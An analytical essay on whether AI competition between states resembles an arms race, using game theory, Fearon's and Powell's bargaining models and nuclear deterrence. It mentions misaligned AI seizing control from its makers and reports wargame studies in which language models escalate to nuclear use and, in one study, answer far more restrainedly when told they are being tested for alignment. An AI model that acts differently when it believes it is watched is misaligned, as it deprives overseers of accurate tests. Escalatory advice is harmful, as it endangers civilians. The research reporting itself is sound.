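When both countries adopt the technology, A values the result at 5 − 5w. Suppose A could keep the technology from B, perhaps by refusing to sell it advanced chips, at a cost of c in lost sales. B would then get 3, and A would value the result at 5 − c − 3w. Denial is better for A if

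5 − c − 3w > 5 − 5w, which simplifies to 2w > c.

B loses two units, and A values that loss at 2w. If denial reduces A's own payoff by one unit, A benefits only when w is above 0.5. If w is 0, A never benefits from denial, however small the reduction. Whether A adopts the technology does not depend on w, because A's adoption does not change what B receives. A government concerned with relative gains therefore has a reason to restrain its rival but not itself.

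If both countries can do this to each other by giving up one unit, each ends up with 2 instead of 5. As long as w is between 0.5 and 1, each still prefers denial whatever the other does, and both end up worse off by their own standards. They face a prisoner's dilemma even though the technology is profitable and neither side has built a weapon.

Philip Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds a similar trap in a model of the United States and China. Cooperation gives the highest growth, but in a single round both countries choose sabotage. Adding "wonder weapons", repeated rounds or pre-emptive strikes makes the rivalry worse. Cooperation becomes possible only when Root adds dangers such as misuse and AI that escapes its makers' control. The result depends on the payoffs Root chose. Two governments playing the adoption game with w at 0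 would have no reason to sabotage each other.

Much therefore depends on what determines w. Realists in international relations long assumed that states care mainly about relative gains, while their liberal critics assumed that states care mainly about absolute gains. Robert Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, proposed a game-theoretic model in which the concern for relative gains varies with the constraints that states face. The model therefore doesn't need to assume that states differ in their preferences, and many of the differences between the two schools appear as special cases of it. Powell's model does not use the weight w, which is shorthand for the behaviour he wanted to explain.

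*'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), an essay by a political scientist, discusses this paper alongside a 1994 paper by Powell. It concludes that the two schools treated how much a state worries about relative gains as a cause, when it is an effect of the state's security, including how easily others could attack it.

A numerical example, which is not Powell's, shows how this could work. Two states each receive 5 units from the technology, and neither cares about the other's wealth for its own sake. War may come later, with probability q. Each state's chance of winning equals its share of their combined payoffs, and the loser forfeits 50 units. When the payoffs are equal, each state has an even chance of losing, so each expects to lose 25q. If one state gives up 0.5 to deny its rival the technology, it has 4.5 and the rival has 3. Its chance of winning rises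 to 60 per cent, and its expected loss falls by 5q to 20q. Denial is therefore worthwhile if the probability of war is above 10 per cent.

A state that thought war impossible would act as if w were 0, while one that put the chance at 20 per cent would act as if w were 0.5. This is good support for the claim that cheaper production alone gives rivals little reason to fight. It also shows that once the chance of war is high enough, a government has a reason to keep its rival from using AI in car factories as well as in the military.

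The example assumes that denial does not make war more likely. If the chance of war is 20 per cent, denial is worthwhile because it reduces the average loss from 5 to 4 in exchange for giving up 0.5. But if the rival's anger raises the chance to 25 per cent, the average loss returns to 5 and the state has given up 0.5 without any benefit. Governments that consider only how denial affects relative strength will therefore deny too much.

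In an exchange between Grieco, Powell and Snidal (1993), the realist Joseph Grieco called Powell's model constructive but said that it ignored other sources of sensitivity to relative gains. Bargaining could be one, since a richer state can hold out longer in trade talks and offer more to undecided allies even when nobody expects a war. If so, w would not fall all the way to 0 in peacetime, though it seems unlikely to rise very high. Duncan Snidal defended a different result, that concern for relative gains has less effect as the number of states increases. If a government spread the same w evenly over four rivals, denying the technology to one of them would be worthwhile only if w/2 exceeded the cost. This effect is weaker for AI than for most technologies, because two states are so far ahead of the others.

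### Who builds AI and who buys it

The US Army ran the Manhattan Project, and the government was its only customer. The project cost about $2 billion, or over $30 billion in today's money, and had no commercial revenue. DuPont, the chemical company that built and operated the plutonium works at Hanford, accepted a fee of one dollar above its costs.

Private companies build today's leading AI models, mostly with private money. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* puts the four firms' planned capital spending for the year at around twenty times the total cost of the Manhattan Project, though not all of it is for AI. AI developers already earn substantial revenue. Anthropic's annualised revenue passed $65 billion by the end of July, according to a single source cited in Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source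 says* (2026). Axios's *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (2026) gave a similar figure for OpenAI in September, also from unnamed sources.

Most buyers are still experimenting. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40 per cent of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. But the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 per cent. Among American firms of all sizes, the share using AI rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months, according to Census data cited in the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026). Many adopters are therefore still hoping for part of the payoff of 5.

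James Lewis, writing for CEPA, a think tank on European policy, concludes that competition in AI is largely commercial and that revenue and market share are its most reliable measures. In earlier arms races, governments could count battleships or missiles. Lewis points out that nobody spoke of an "internet arms race" 25 years ago, although the internet changed a great deal.

However, governments also involve themselves in AI development. Before the US energy secretary spoke of a second Manhattan Project, a commission that advises the US Congress on China had called in 2024 for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum recount. Some companies gain from such talk. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes two, Palantir and Scale, that promoted the idea of a race while winning defence contracts. Palantir's were worth up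 to $10 billion, and Scale received one worth $249 million in 2022. The timing does not prove that the companies won the contracts by promoting a race, but a firm that sells to the armed forces does better when officials expect a war.

When a government denies a rival the technology, the chipmakers and laboratories that would have sold it bear much of the cost. They therefore have a reason to say that the danger of war is low, while defence contractors have a reason to say that it is high. Nuclear weapons production creates no such division because the government is the only customer. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) observes that companies want to make their models widely available because that is how they earn money. Without restrictions, they would sell to both rivals and narrow the gap between them.

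### Grace's case against racing

Grace also denies that AI is clearly an arms race, for a different reason. She accepts that companies and governments are racing, but doubts that racing is in their interest, because the AI they build may destroy them along with everyone else. Researchers call an AI system misaligned if its goals conflict with those of its makers. A sufficiently capable misaligned system might take control from them.

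She makes the point by changing the rules of her arms race. In the "suicide race", everyone loses ten units if anyone builds, and each builder also pays the usual one unit. Nobody who understood this game would build, whatever the others did. In a milder version, there is a 50 per cent chance of disaster if anyone builds, and if disaster does not follow, the ordinary rules of the arms race apply. The average payoffs are then:

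| | B waits | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 0, 0 | −10, −1 |
| A builds | −1, −10 | −6, −6 |

Each country does best by copying the other, waiting if it waits and building if it builds. Two countries that trusted each other could therefore both wait, and neither would have a reason to break the arrangement. With the same payoffs, building is always better if the chance of disaster is below 45 per cent and never better if it is above 90 per cent. Between those levels, each country's choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

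Grace stresses that she made up the numbers and that human extinction would be far more than ten times as bad as bearing the cost of building AI. If the loss from disaster were 1,000 units, building alone would make sense only when the risk was below about 0.9 per cent. But the upper threshold would stay at 90 per cent, because a country whose rival is already building faces the disaster whether it joins in or not. (This assumes that a second project adds no danger.) Higher stakes give a country more reason to wait while its rival waits, but they do little to assure it that the rival will wait.

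In a more elaborate model, each side divides its effort between speed and safety, and some of its safety work also helps the other. Grace gives an example in which a country does best by putting everything into safety, even though the conditions seem to favour racing. Misaligned AGI has only a 7 per cent chance of causing doom, and the rival puts nothing into safety and is somewhat more likely to misuse a victory. The country gives up any chance of winning, but half the benefit of its safety work goes to the rival, and losing to a much safer rival is better than winning carelessly. This result depends on the rival using the research, which a government in a hurry might not do.

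In a 2023 TIME article, Grace compared the situation to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. One person decides to sprint, confident of being more careful than Bob, who might sprint anyway. *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) describes several cities hurrying to drag wooden horses through their own gates before their enemies do. Nobody knows whether the horses contain treasure or soldiers, so seeing other cities bring theirs in is a poor reason for a city to do the same.

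Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum agree that racing to AGI is in nobody's interest. They accept that racing might be justified against an opponent that was certain to race, but they think such certainty is implausible and point out that a country's own actions affect what its opponent does.

This reasoning is persuasive about superintelligence if the risk is as high as many researchers think. In Grace's 2022 survey of more than 550 AI researchers, described in her TIME article, nearly half put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10 per cent or more. The reasoning applies less to the AI that firms buy now, because they do not expect it to destroy them. The danger also does not require a war, since two friendly countries could each release a misaligned system for the income.

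### Why profit makes restraint harder

Grace's simple games leave out peacetime income. Suppose that a builder also earned ten units from ordinary sales if no disaster followed. At even odds of disaster, and with the ten-unit loss from disaster that Grace originally assumed, building alone would be worth 4 units on average instead of −1. A country would then build even if it were certain that its rival would not, so mutual waiting would no longer be stable. If the loss from disaster were 1,000 units, the same income would raise the highest risk at which building alone made sense from 0.9 to about 1.9 per cent. That threshold is still low, but a minister who thinks the risk is 1 per cent would switch from waiting to building.

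A weapon that nobody wants to use is relatively easy to give up, because an agreement saves both sides money. If countries agree to give up a profitable technology, each loses income every year and has firms and voters who would like it back. The usual view that a commercial technology is less dangerous than a weapon is therefore only partly right. Countries have reason to build AI for profit as well as out of fear, so they would keep building it after the fear had gone.

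Countries have nevertheless held back technologies that would have been profitable. Grace lists nuclear energy, human cloning and genetic modification of people among those that caution or ethics has slowed. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Economic pressure to develop a technology can also be weaker than it looks. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody tried seriously to turn it into a drug until 1939. These cases show that not every profitable technology is unstoppable. But a country that went without a strep vaccine did not risk military defeat by a neighbour that had one.

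AI may give a country that fear, because the same system can serve a factory and an army. A model that plans deliveries for a supermarket can plan them for a division, and a rival that sees a new data centre cannot easily tell what it is for. Each country may be playing the adoption game while appearing to the other to be playing the arms race. Lewis would object that AI is a software tool, "not easily made lethal", with many steps between better software and greater power. That makes the fear less urgent, but software does not have to be lethal to help supply an army. In a 2021 analysis for CNAS, a Washington security think tank, Paul Scharre compares AI to electricity rather than to a missile. He rejects talk of an arms race but still finds real risks in military competition over AI.

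### Who argues that the danger depends on war

*Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) makes the closest published argument to the four-step one. It holds that nuclear deterrence matters more to the outcome of the AGI race than AGI itself. If AGI leaves deterrence intact, the winner of the race will not rule the world, because the losers can still destroy the winner. If AGI breaks deterrence, everyone is in danger no matter who wins. In both cases, AGI's effect on relations between the great powers depends on its effect on their ability to fight.

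Their claim is narrower than the four-step argument, since it concerns AGI and nuclear-armed states, and they do not say that cheaper production is harmless. They expect AGI to be extremely useful in war, and compare it to giving the Allies tens of millions of Oppenheimers. Sam Roggeveen of the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, adds that whether AI is a race depends partly on whether it will be a "super weapon", and partly on whether the United States and China are in a struggle for survival, as in the Second World War, or a contest for advantage, as in the Cold War. It mattered a great deal that Nazi Germany did not get the bomb first, but it is less clear that coming second or third made as much difference during the Cold War.

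Goldstein and Salib's reassurance also has a limit. Nuclear weapons deter attacks that threaten a state's existence, but American weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because the stakes for Americans were too low to risk a nuclear exchange. A state with AGI might therefore start more wars through smaller countries, and win them, without attacking a nuclear power directly. If the United States lost the race to AGI, it could still defend its own territory, but it could hardly threaten nuclear war over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea.

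## How a change in power, cost or information can lead to war

A state that fears a rival's growing strength can make a deal instead of fighting. War kills people and destroys part of what the two sides want, so both would do better to agree beforehand on roughly the terms that fighting would produce. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon proposed reasons why states sometimes fail to reach such a deal. His account, known as the bargaining model of war, helps to distinguish the effects of AI that could start a war from those that would only change the terms of a settlement.

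### Why rivals can usually find a deal

Suppose two states both want a province worth 100 units. Each has an even chance of winning a war, which would cost each of them 10. Each therefore expects 40 from fighting, so any division that gives both at least 40 is at least as good for both as war. The stronger bargainer might get 60 and the other 40, or they might split the province equally. Each state's acceptable share runs from 40 to 60, a range of 20 units, which equals the total cost of the war.

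If one state becomes stronger, this range moves but does not shrink. With an 80 per cent chance of winning, the stronger state expects 70 from war and the weaker one 10, so any deal that gives the stronger state between 70 and 90 suits both. This supports the claim that cheaper production alone gives rivals little reason to fight, because a country that has grown rich can ask for more and its neighbour does better to concede than to resist.

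In Fearon's account, deals fail when one side cannot trust the other to keep its word, or when the two disagree about who would win and have reasons to hide what they know. He also considered disputes over things that cannot be divided, but thought them less important because states can usually offer compensation. Simon Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies Fearon's model to a conflict between people and AI systems, and much of the reasoning carries over to rival states. Because the model treats each state as a single calculating actor, it leaves out leaders who gain personally from a war that ruins their country.

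### When one side is getting stronger

Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) shows how a change in relative strength can prevent a deal. In a simple case, a declining state, D, and a rising state, R, divide a prize worth 1 in every period, forever. The prize could be a year's revenue from a disputed region. Both states value a unit received next period at δ, which is slightly below 1, so the whole stream is worth 1 + δ + δ² + … = 1/(1 − δ), or 10 if δ is 0.9.

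A war settles the dispute permanently. The winner takes the whole stream, and the two states pay costs of cD and cR, measured in units of one period's prize. R's chance of winning is p1 now and p2 from the next period onwards. If D fights now, it expects

(1 − p1)/(1 − δ) − cD

If D waits, the most it can get now is this period's entire prize, worth 1. From the next period on, R will accept nothing less than it could get by fighting, which is p2/(1 − δ) − cR. That leaves D with at most (1 − p2)/(1 − δ) + cR, which D discounts by δ because it comes later. Waiting is therefore worth at most

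1 + δ[(1 − p2)/(1 − δ) + cR]

D fights if the first expression is larger than the second. Multiplying both by 1 − δ and cancelling terms gives the condition for war:

δp2 − p1 > (1 − δ)(cD + δcR)

Suppose the two sides are equally strong today (p1 = 0.5), δ = 0.9, and war would cost each side 0.5. The right-hand side is then 0.1 × (0.5 + 0.45) = 0.095, and D fights if p2 is above 0.66. At that level R is almost twice as likely to win as D, so R must nearly double its relative strength in one period. If war would instead cost each side 5, no shift is large enough to make D fight, because fighting now would give D half of a stream worth 10, minus 5, which is zero.

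The war at the lower cost is wasteful for both. Suppose R's chance of winning will rise to 0.8. D expects 4.5 from fighting now and at most 3.25 from waiting. If R could promise D an extra 0.14 of the prize in every later period, D would be willing to wait, and R would also do better than in a war today. But once R is strong, it could expect 7.5 from a war and only about 6.1 from keeping its promise. D can work this out in advance, so it has no reason to rely on the promise even if R means it today, a difficulty known as the commitment problem.

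The result assumes that both states know the chances of winning, that no third state can intervene or enforce a promise, and that D can slow R's rise only by war. It also assumes that D receives all the benefit of avoiding a later war. If R instead took all of that benefit once it was strong, D would fight whenever p2 exceeded 0.56. Finally, the result assumes that the prize stays the same size, but AI would probably make both countries richer. That growth would make war more costly if fighting interrupted it.

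The speed of the shift matters most. If R's economy grew at 30 per cent a year and D's at 3, as in the earlier illustration, and strength followed output, R's chance of winning would rise from 0.5 to 0.56 in one year and to 0.76 in five. With costs of 0.5 and periods of a year, that is too slow to cause war, because R can concede enough each year to make waiting worthwhile for D. A rise from 0.5 to 0.76 within a single year would cause war.

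D's decision also depends on how strong R already is. If R already has an 80 per cent chance of winning, D will fight only if p2 exceeds 0.99, because D would probably lose today's war too. If R's chance is only 20 per cent, a rise to 33 per cent is enough. A rival would therefore have little reason to attack a leading state that used AI to extend its lead, but the leader would have more reason to attack a weaker state that was catching up very quickly. *AI and the Probability of Conflict*, an essay that its author calls speculative, makes a similar argument in words. It argues that a leader with rapidly improving AGI would face little resistance from a challenger too weak to strike first. If the challenger were ahead in AGI, in its view, the leader might want to strike, but fear of nuclear retaliation would deter it.

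In most years, steam and electricity changed the relative strength of states too slowly to meet Powell's condition. Goldstein points out that AI systems sometimes gain abilities abruptly as developers add data and computing power. Abrupt gains are harder to bargain over because they leave no time for gradual compensation. However, armed forces may be as slow to use a sudden gain in AI as they were to use radio.

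*AI and the Probability of Conflict* recounts a 1958 argument by the political scientist Samuel Huntington that races to build better weapons are less likely to end in war than races to build more of them, because the next invention could put the country that is behind ahead. This is a good argument about AI races as long as the leader keeps changing. It would fail if one country's AI improved so fast that no other country could catch up.

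D acts on its estimate of p2, which may be wrong. In an analysis of AGI for Perry World House, Alex Weisiger expects the first country to deploy it in war to gain less than enthusiasts suppose. He concludes that military AI will be politically destabilising only if leaders accept exaggerated claims about its immediate effects. Leaders could plausibly accept such claims, given how officials already talk about winning the AI race.

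### When fighting becomes cheaper

Lower costs do not cause war by themselves. If fighting over the province cost each state 1 instead of 10, each would expect 49 from war, and they could still agree on an equal split. But the range of acceptable deals would shrink from 20 units to 2, so a small misjudgement could put an offer outside it. Lower costs also reduce the shift in power a declining state will tolerate. The figures below come from Powell's condition, with equal strength today and a δ of 0.9.

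| Cost of war to each side, in periods of the prize | D fights if R's later chance of winning exceeds | Required increase in R's relative strength |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | no value is high enough | none is enough |
| 2 | 0.98 | 44-fold |
| 0.5 | 0.66 | 1.95-fold |
| 0.1 | 0.58 | 1.4-fold |

AI could lower these costs by letting machines do more of the fighting. A government that sends uncrewed aircraft and vehicles loses fewer soldiers, so its voters may tolerate a war they would otherwise oppose. Copies of an AI system cost almost nothing, as *AI and the Probability of Conflict* points out. Leaders may also believe that a war begun in cyberspace would stay there, although a country whose power stations had stopped working might reply with missiles.

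Weisiger gives reasons to doubt that AI would let strong states fight each other without heavy losses. In Ukraine, drones have led to defences ranging from sophisticated targeted jamming to simple netting. When well-equipped armies fight, the firepower is so intense that no system survives for long, so an army that relied on AI would need a constant supply of new machines. Such a war might kill fewer of the attacker's soldiers but still exhaust its industrial capacity. It could also kill a great many civilians in the country under attack, though the government that started the war may give little weight to their deaths.

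The costs of war matter relative to what the winner gains, and AI might raise those gains too. Much of a modern economy's value is in its workforce, which an invader cannot easily force to do skilled work. If AI did most of that work, more of the value would lie in mines, power stations and computer equipment, which soldiers can seize. Conquest could then become more profitable. However, defenders could wreck a data centre before retreating, and the argument applies only to an economy far more automated than any that exists.

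### Whether AI favours attack or defence

If attacking first improves a state's chances enough, no division of the prize will prevent war. Suppose that whichever state attacks first has a 65 per cent chance of taking a province worth 100. Each state then expects 55 from attacking first, after the cost of war, and the province can't be divided so that both get 55. War can therefore break out even if neither state is growing stronger or has misjudged the other.

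The researchers Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argue that this advantage depends on how much both sides have invested. As *AI and the Probability of Conflict* summarises their argument, the first drone swarms and AI-assisted cyberattacks would favour the attacker, but continued build-up on both sides would eventually favour the defender. A defender with few resources has to leave gaps, but with enough resources it can find and close them, after which the attacker gains little from further investment.

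When attackers and defenders both get better at finding software flaws, a cyberattack's chance of success can rise and then fall. In an invented example, a piece of software has ten flaws. The attacker and the defender search it separately, each with the same chance of finding any given flaw, and the defender repairs every flaw it finds. If that chance is 10 per cent, the attacker has a 61 per cent chance of finding at least one flaw that the defender has missed. If both sides search harder and the chance of finding each flaw rises to 50 per cent, the attacker's chance of success rises to 94 per cent. It falls back to 61 per cent when the chance of finding each flaw reaches 90 per cent, and to 9 per cent when that chance reaches 99 per cent.

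Better AI on both sides could therefore make cyberattacks more dangerous for some years and then much less dangerous. The security expert Bruce Schneier also expects AI to help defenders more than attackers, because defence now relies too heavily on people. But the example assumes that software is repaired immediately, and hospitals and water companies often run old software for years after a repair becomes available. On land, Weisiger expects well-supplied defensive positions to become even harder to attack as they incorporate AI.

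Garfinkel and Dafoe are cautious about all such forecasts because earlier ones failed. Before the First World War, many people thought that the attacker had the advantage, but trench warfare favored the defender. The mistaken belief was still dangerous because a general who expects the attacker to win has a reason to attack early. None of this makes attacking a nuclear power less dangerous unless AI also weakens that country's ability to retaliate.

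### When strength is hard to judge

Two states can also fail to reach a deal because both are too confident. If the province is worth 100, war costs each state 10, and each thinks it has a 70 per cent chance of winning, then each expects to gain 60 from war. No division of the province gives both that much. They could avoid this by showing each other their forces, but a weak state has a reason to bluff, and a strong one may not want to reveal how it plans to win.

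AI makes this problem worse. Governments can count a rival's aircraft and missiles, but Rendall and colleagues observe that AI is harder to count and that measurements of what it can do are often imprecise. Two governments may reach different conclusions from the same evidence. One may also enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival's hackers are already inside its systems. Goldstein adds that nobody has fought a war with the new weapons, so neither side can learn much from past wars.

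Governments find it harder to reveal what they can do with software than to reveal physical weapons. A government can display a missile at a parade, and the missile works just as well afterwards. If it proves that it can break into a rival's radar network, the rival will repair the weakness. The state that most needs to demonstrate such a capability to avoid a war may therefore lose it by doing so.

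Uncertainty can also make leaders cautious, and probably often does. Generals who do not know whether the enemy has disabled their communications have a reason not to attack. War becomes more likely only when each side assumes that the facts it is unsure of are in its favour.

### Less time to correct a mistake

Wars might also begin without anyone deciding that fighting was worthwhile. On 9 November 1979, American air-defence aircraft, none carrying nuclear weapons, took off in response to a false warning of a missile attack. Someone had mistakenly transmitted a recorded exercise beyond the headquarters that watched for attacks on North America. Built-in checks exposed the error in less than six minutes and the aircraft returned, according to a diplomatic account cited in Eurasia Review's *A Simulated War Must Never Become A Real Military Order*.

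Checks that took six minutes were fast enough because the response took longer than that to become dangerous. A system that could retaliate within one minute would have acted before the checks were complete. Faster machines can also speed up the checks, but some confirmation depends on events in the outside world. Officers may need to wait for another radar to show the same missile, or to see whether there is an explosion.

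Eurasia Review gives a hypothetical example of how AI could produce a similar error. During an exercise, one AI assistant summarises an invented missile strike, a second turns the summary into a briefing, and a third retrieves the briefing and recommends an urgent response. If the label marking the strike as fictional is lost along the way, an officer sees several reports that seem to confirm one another but all have the same invented source. The US Army reported in October 2026 that American, British and Polish forces had tested AI planning tools together in an exercise, and its announcement mentioned no such failure.

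Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that people will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would keep to this, and point to the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating a launch. A state that feared losing its leadership in a surprise attack might find automation attractive. Human control also gives less protection when an official has two minutes to approve a recommendation and only an AI system's summary to judge it by.

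A mistaken attack does not have to become a war, since both sides still lose by fighting. But the victim cannot see whether the attack was deliberate, and an apology does not prove it was a mistake, because a deliberate attacker would also apologize.

### What language models do in simulated crises

Researchers have begun to test how large language models, the systems behind chatbots, behave in such crises. Rivera, Schneider and colleagues ran wargames with five models in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (early 2024). All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons.

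Kenneth Payne ran the most detailed later simulation, described in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). Three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, played the leaders of two nuclear-armed powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides chose at the same time. At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent backed down only a quarter of the time.

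Payne also built accidents into the game. The program occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one, and only that model knew it was a mistake. At least one accident occurred in 86 per cent of the games. Models reached all-out nuclear war three times. In two of those cases, GPT-5.2 had chosen a less extreme nuclear option, and an accident escalated it.

No model ever chose any of the eight available concessions, which ranged from a minimal one to complete surrender, even when it was losing. This is worrying under the bargaining model, in which peace between unequal states depends on the weaker one conceding something. But the design of the games may partly explain it, since every game had a winner and some instructions encouraged the players to be bold. In the games about a rising and a declining power, the models always reasoned that they should act before the balance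 changed, but the rising side's instructions included the words "this opportunity may not come again".

Deadlines had a large effect. GPT-5.2 lost every game without a time limit, mostly because it held back. It won 75 per cent of the games with a time limit, in which it was much more willing to use nuclear weapons. This resembles Powell's declining state, which fights because it expects to lose if it waits. Payne cautions that only some scenarios had deadlines, so other features of those scenarios might have contributed.

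*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used a simpler test on a much larger scale. It gave eight models 151 scenarios with fixed lists of answers, and varied the wording and the country the model was advising. Each question was asked five times, producing about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, each model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2 per cent of its answers, but threatened to use them in between 8 and 22 per cent. The rate of use is far below the near-universal use in Payne's games, perhaps because no opponent was responding to the models' choices.

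The models were also inconsistent. All five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the crisis questions, and for 24 per cent a model recommended a nuclear option in some answers and a non-nuclear one in others. The average model chose a nuclear threat or strike 31 per cent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. Some of that difference may reflect the two countries' real policies. According to Jensen and colleagues, *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) found that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese than in English.

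The newest experiment with published figures is Maxim Chupilkin's *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (September 2026). He asked 20 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, to imagine leading a country that was considering a full-scale war to change another government's policy. He set five factors to low or high in each scenario, giving 32 combinations: the chance of success, domestic support, civilian deaths, military deaths and economic cost. Every model judged each combination ten times, and then ten more times with "You are tested for alignment with human values" added at the start, for a total of 12,800 judgements.

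On a scale from 0 to 100, the models' average willingness to start the war was 20.7 without the sentence and 7.3 with it. The average fell for every model, and for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview it fell from 26.8 to almost zero. Without the sentence, the chance of success had the most influence on the answers of 17 of the 20 models, but with it, civilian deaths had the most influence for 12. This was mainly because the models gave less weight to success and public support. There was no clear general increase in the weight they gave to civilian deaths.

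The models in Chupilkin's experiment each gave a single number and could not negotiate or respond to a rival's moves, so the results do not show whether they would have preferred a deal. He also used only one sentence, which was very direct, and he notes that the results do not prove that any model was being deceptive. But they suggest that a defence ministry could test an AI adviser, find it restrained, and then receive different advice in a real crisis, leaving the government misinformed about its own side as well as its rival.

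None of these three experiments gave people the same choices, so none can show whether the models are more warlike than human leaders. An earlier study by Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated non-nuclear crisis between the United States and China, and found that the models could be more aggressive. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, described a wargame in which AI players led two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute, and argued that nobody yet knows why models tend to escalate.

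There is also some evidence that a test's format makes models look more aggressive than they are. When Jensen and colleagues reran some questions with "none of the above" as an option, models often used it to combine diplomacy with pressure or to attach conditions to an agreement. In the arms control scenarios, all 14 answers that rejected the listed options proposed conditional cooperation.

### How AI could make war less likely

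AI might also reduce each of the obstacles to a deal. If two governments had accurate forecasts of how a war would go, they would have less reason to be overconfident. AI could search satellite images and shipping records for signs that a rival was preparing to attack, and report if it found none. Rendall and colleagues add that AGI might be less prone than people to the emotions and errors of reasoning that distort decisions in a crisis.

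Payne's games give only limited support to this hope. The models predicted their opponents fairly well in games without deadlines, but made serious mistakes when a deadline approached. In one game, Claude was close to victory on the eleventh of twelve turns and treated GPT-5.2's restraint as weakness. GPT-5.2 then made a strategic nuclear threat and won. Both sides would also have to believe good forecasts, and a government is unlikely to accept its rival's forecast that it would lose a war. If each government relied on its own system, both could still be too confident.

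Monitoring could help with the commitment problem, because states can make bolder promises when they can detect cheating early. AI could probably monitor troops and missiles better than it could monitor AI itself. A missile test is visible from far away, while a new model can run in an ordinary-looking building, and copying it leaves little trace. Inspectors could watch the largest data centres, but they would also need to know what the computers inside were doing.

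Rendall and colleagues mention a more ambitious possibility, that AI could let countries bind themselves to agreements. For instance, R might put part of its future revenue under the control of a system that paid D automatically and that R could not switch off. If both sides trusted the system, this would remove R's temptation to break its promise. The same technology could also make threats binding. Payne cites survey experiments by Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz suggesting that automated systems may make nuclear threats more credible, because people have less control over whether to carry them out. A binding threat may deter an attack, but it removes the chance to reconsider after a false alarm.

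Goldstein proposes better measurement of AI capabilities and limits on how fast they grow. In the two-state example, a limit on speed could prevent war without stopping R's rise. If R's chance of winning went from 0.5 to 0.8 in one period, D would fight. If it rose to 0.8 in equal steps over three periods, and R gave D the whole prize in each period, D would be slightly better off waiting. R would still end up stronger. The main difficulty would be proving to D that R was keeping to the slower pace.

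## Whether AI could undo nuclear deterrence

In the two-state example, D had reason to fight early because R could later win the whole prize in a war. If D has nuclear weapons that would survive an attack, R's growing strength matters much less, because D could still destroy R's cities even if R won every battle. Much of the dispute about AI and war therefore depends on whether AI could take that protection away.

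James Fearon argues in *One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution* (Perry World House, 2025) that nuclear forces now make North Korea quite secure against invasion, although it has less than half of South Korea's population and 7 per cent of the United States'. Before 1945, a country that small would have been almost helpless against a determined great power unless another great power protected it. Following the strategist Thomas Schelling, Fearon says nuclear weapons were revolutionary less because of the size of the explosion than because they let a state destroy a country's cities without first defeating its army.

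Fearon compares earlier conflicts between great powers to wrestling matches, which the stronger side usually wins, and conflicts between nuclear powers to auctions, where each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The weaker side can win such an auction if it cares more. On this view, even enormous economic growth from AI would not let a country conquer a nuclear-armed rival. In a 2026 interview on the podcast of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, put the combined economic advantage of the United States and South Korea over North Korea at about 1,000 to one. That advantage has given the two countries little power to make North Korea do anything it strongly opposes.

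Goldstein and Salib argue that AGI will either leave deterrence intact or break it. If AGI let one country disable its rivals' arsenals, that country would soon be the only nuclear power and could demand tribute or annex territory. They add that before then, countries would take desperate risks to keep their ability to retaliate. This division is useful but a little too simple, because a nuclear force can also become partly vulnerable. Governments would then have to decide how much retaliation they could bear.

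### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

Missile submarines are the hardest nuclear forces to find. An attacker would have to locate every one on patrol and destroy them all within minutes, while also attacking the rival's forces on land. The search would cover tens of millions of square miles. Radar hardly penetrates seawater, so navies mostly listen for submarines, but modern ones are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another.

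AI could help find submarines by combining signals that reveal little on their own. These include faint sounds, the slight disturbance a steel hull causes in the earth's magnetic field, and the wake a submerged submarine leaves on the surface, which radar satellites can detect in some conditions. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) proposes a large constellation of radar satellites, along with others that scan the sea with lasers. Pimpale says the lasers could find submarines down to 200 metres, which includes their usual depths, but only in clear weather. The satellites would see each submarine only now and then, so underwater drones would have to follow it.

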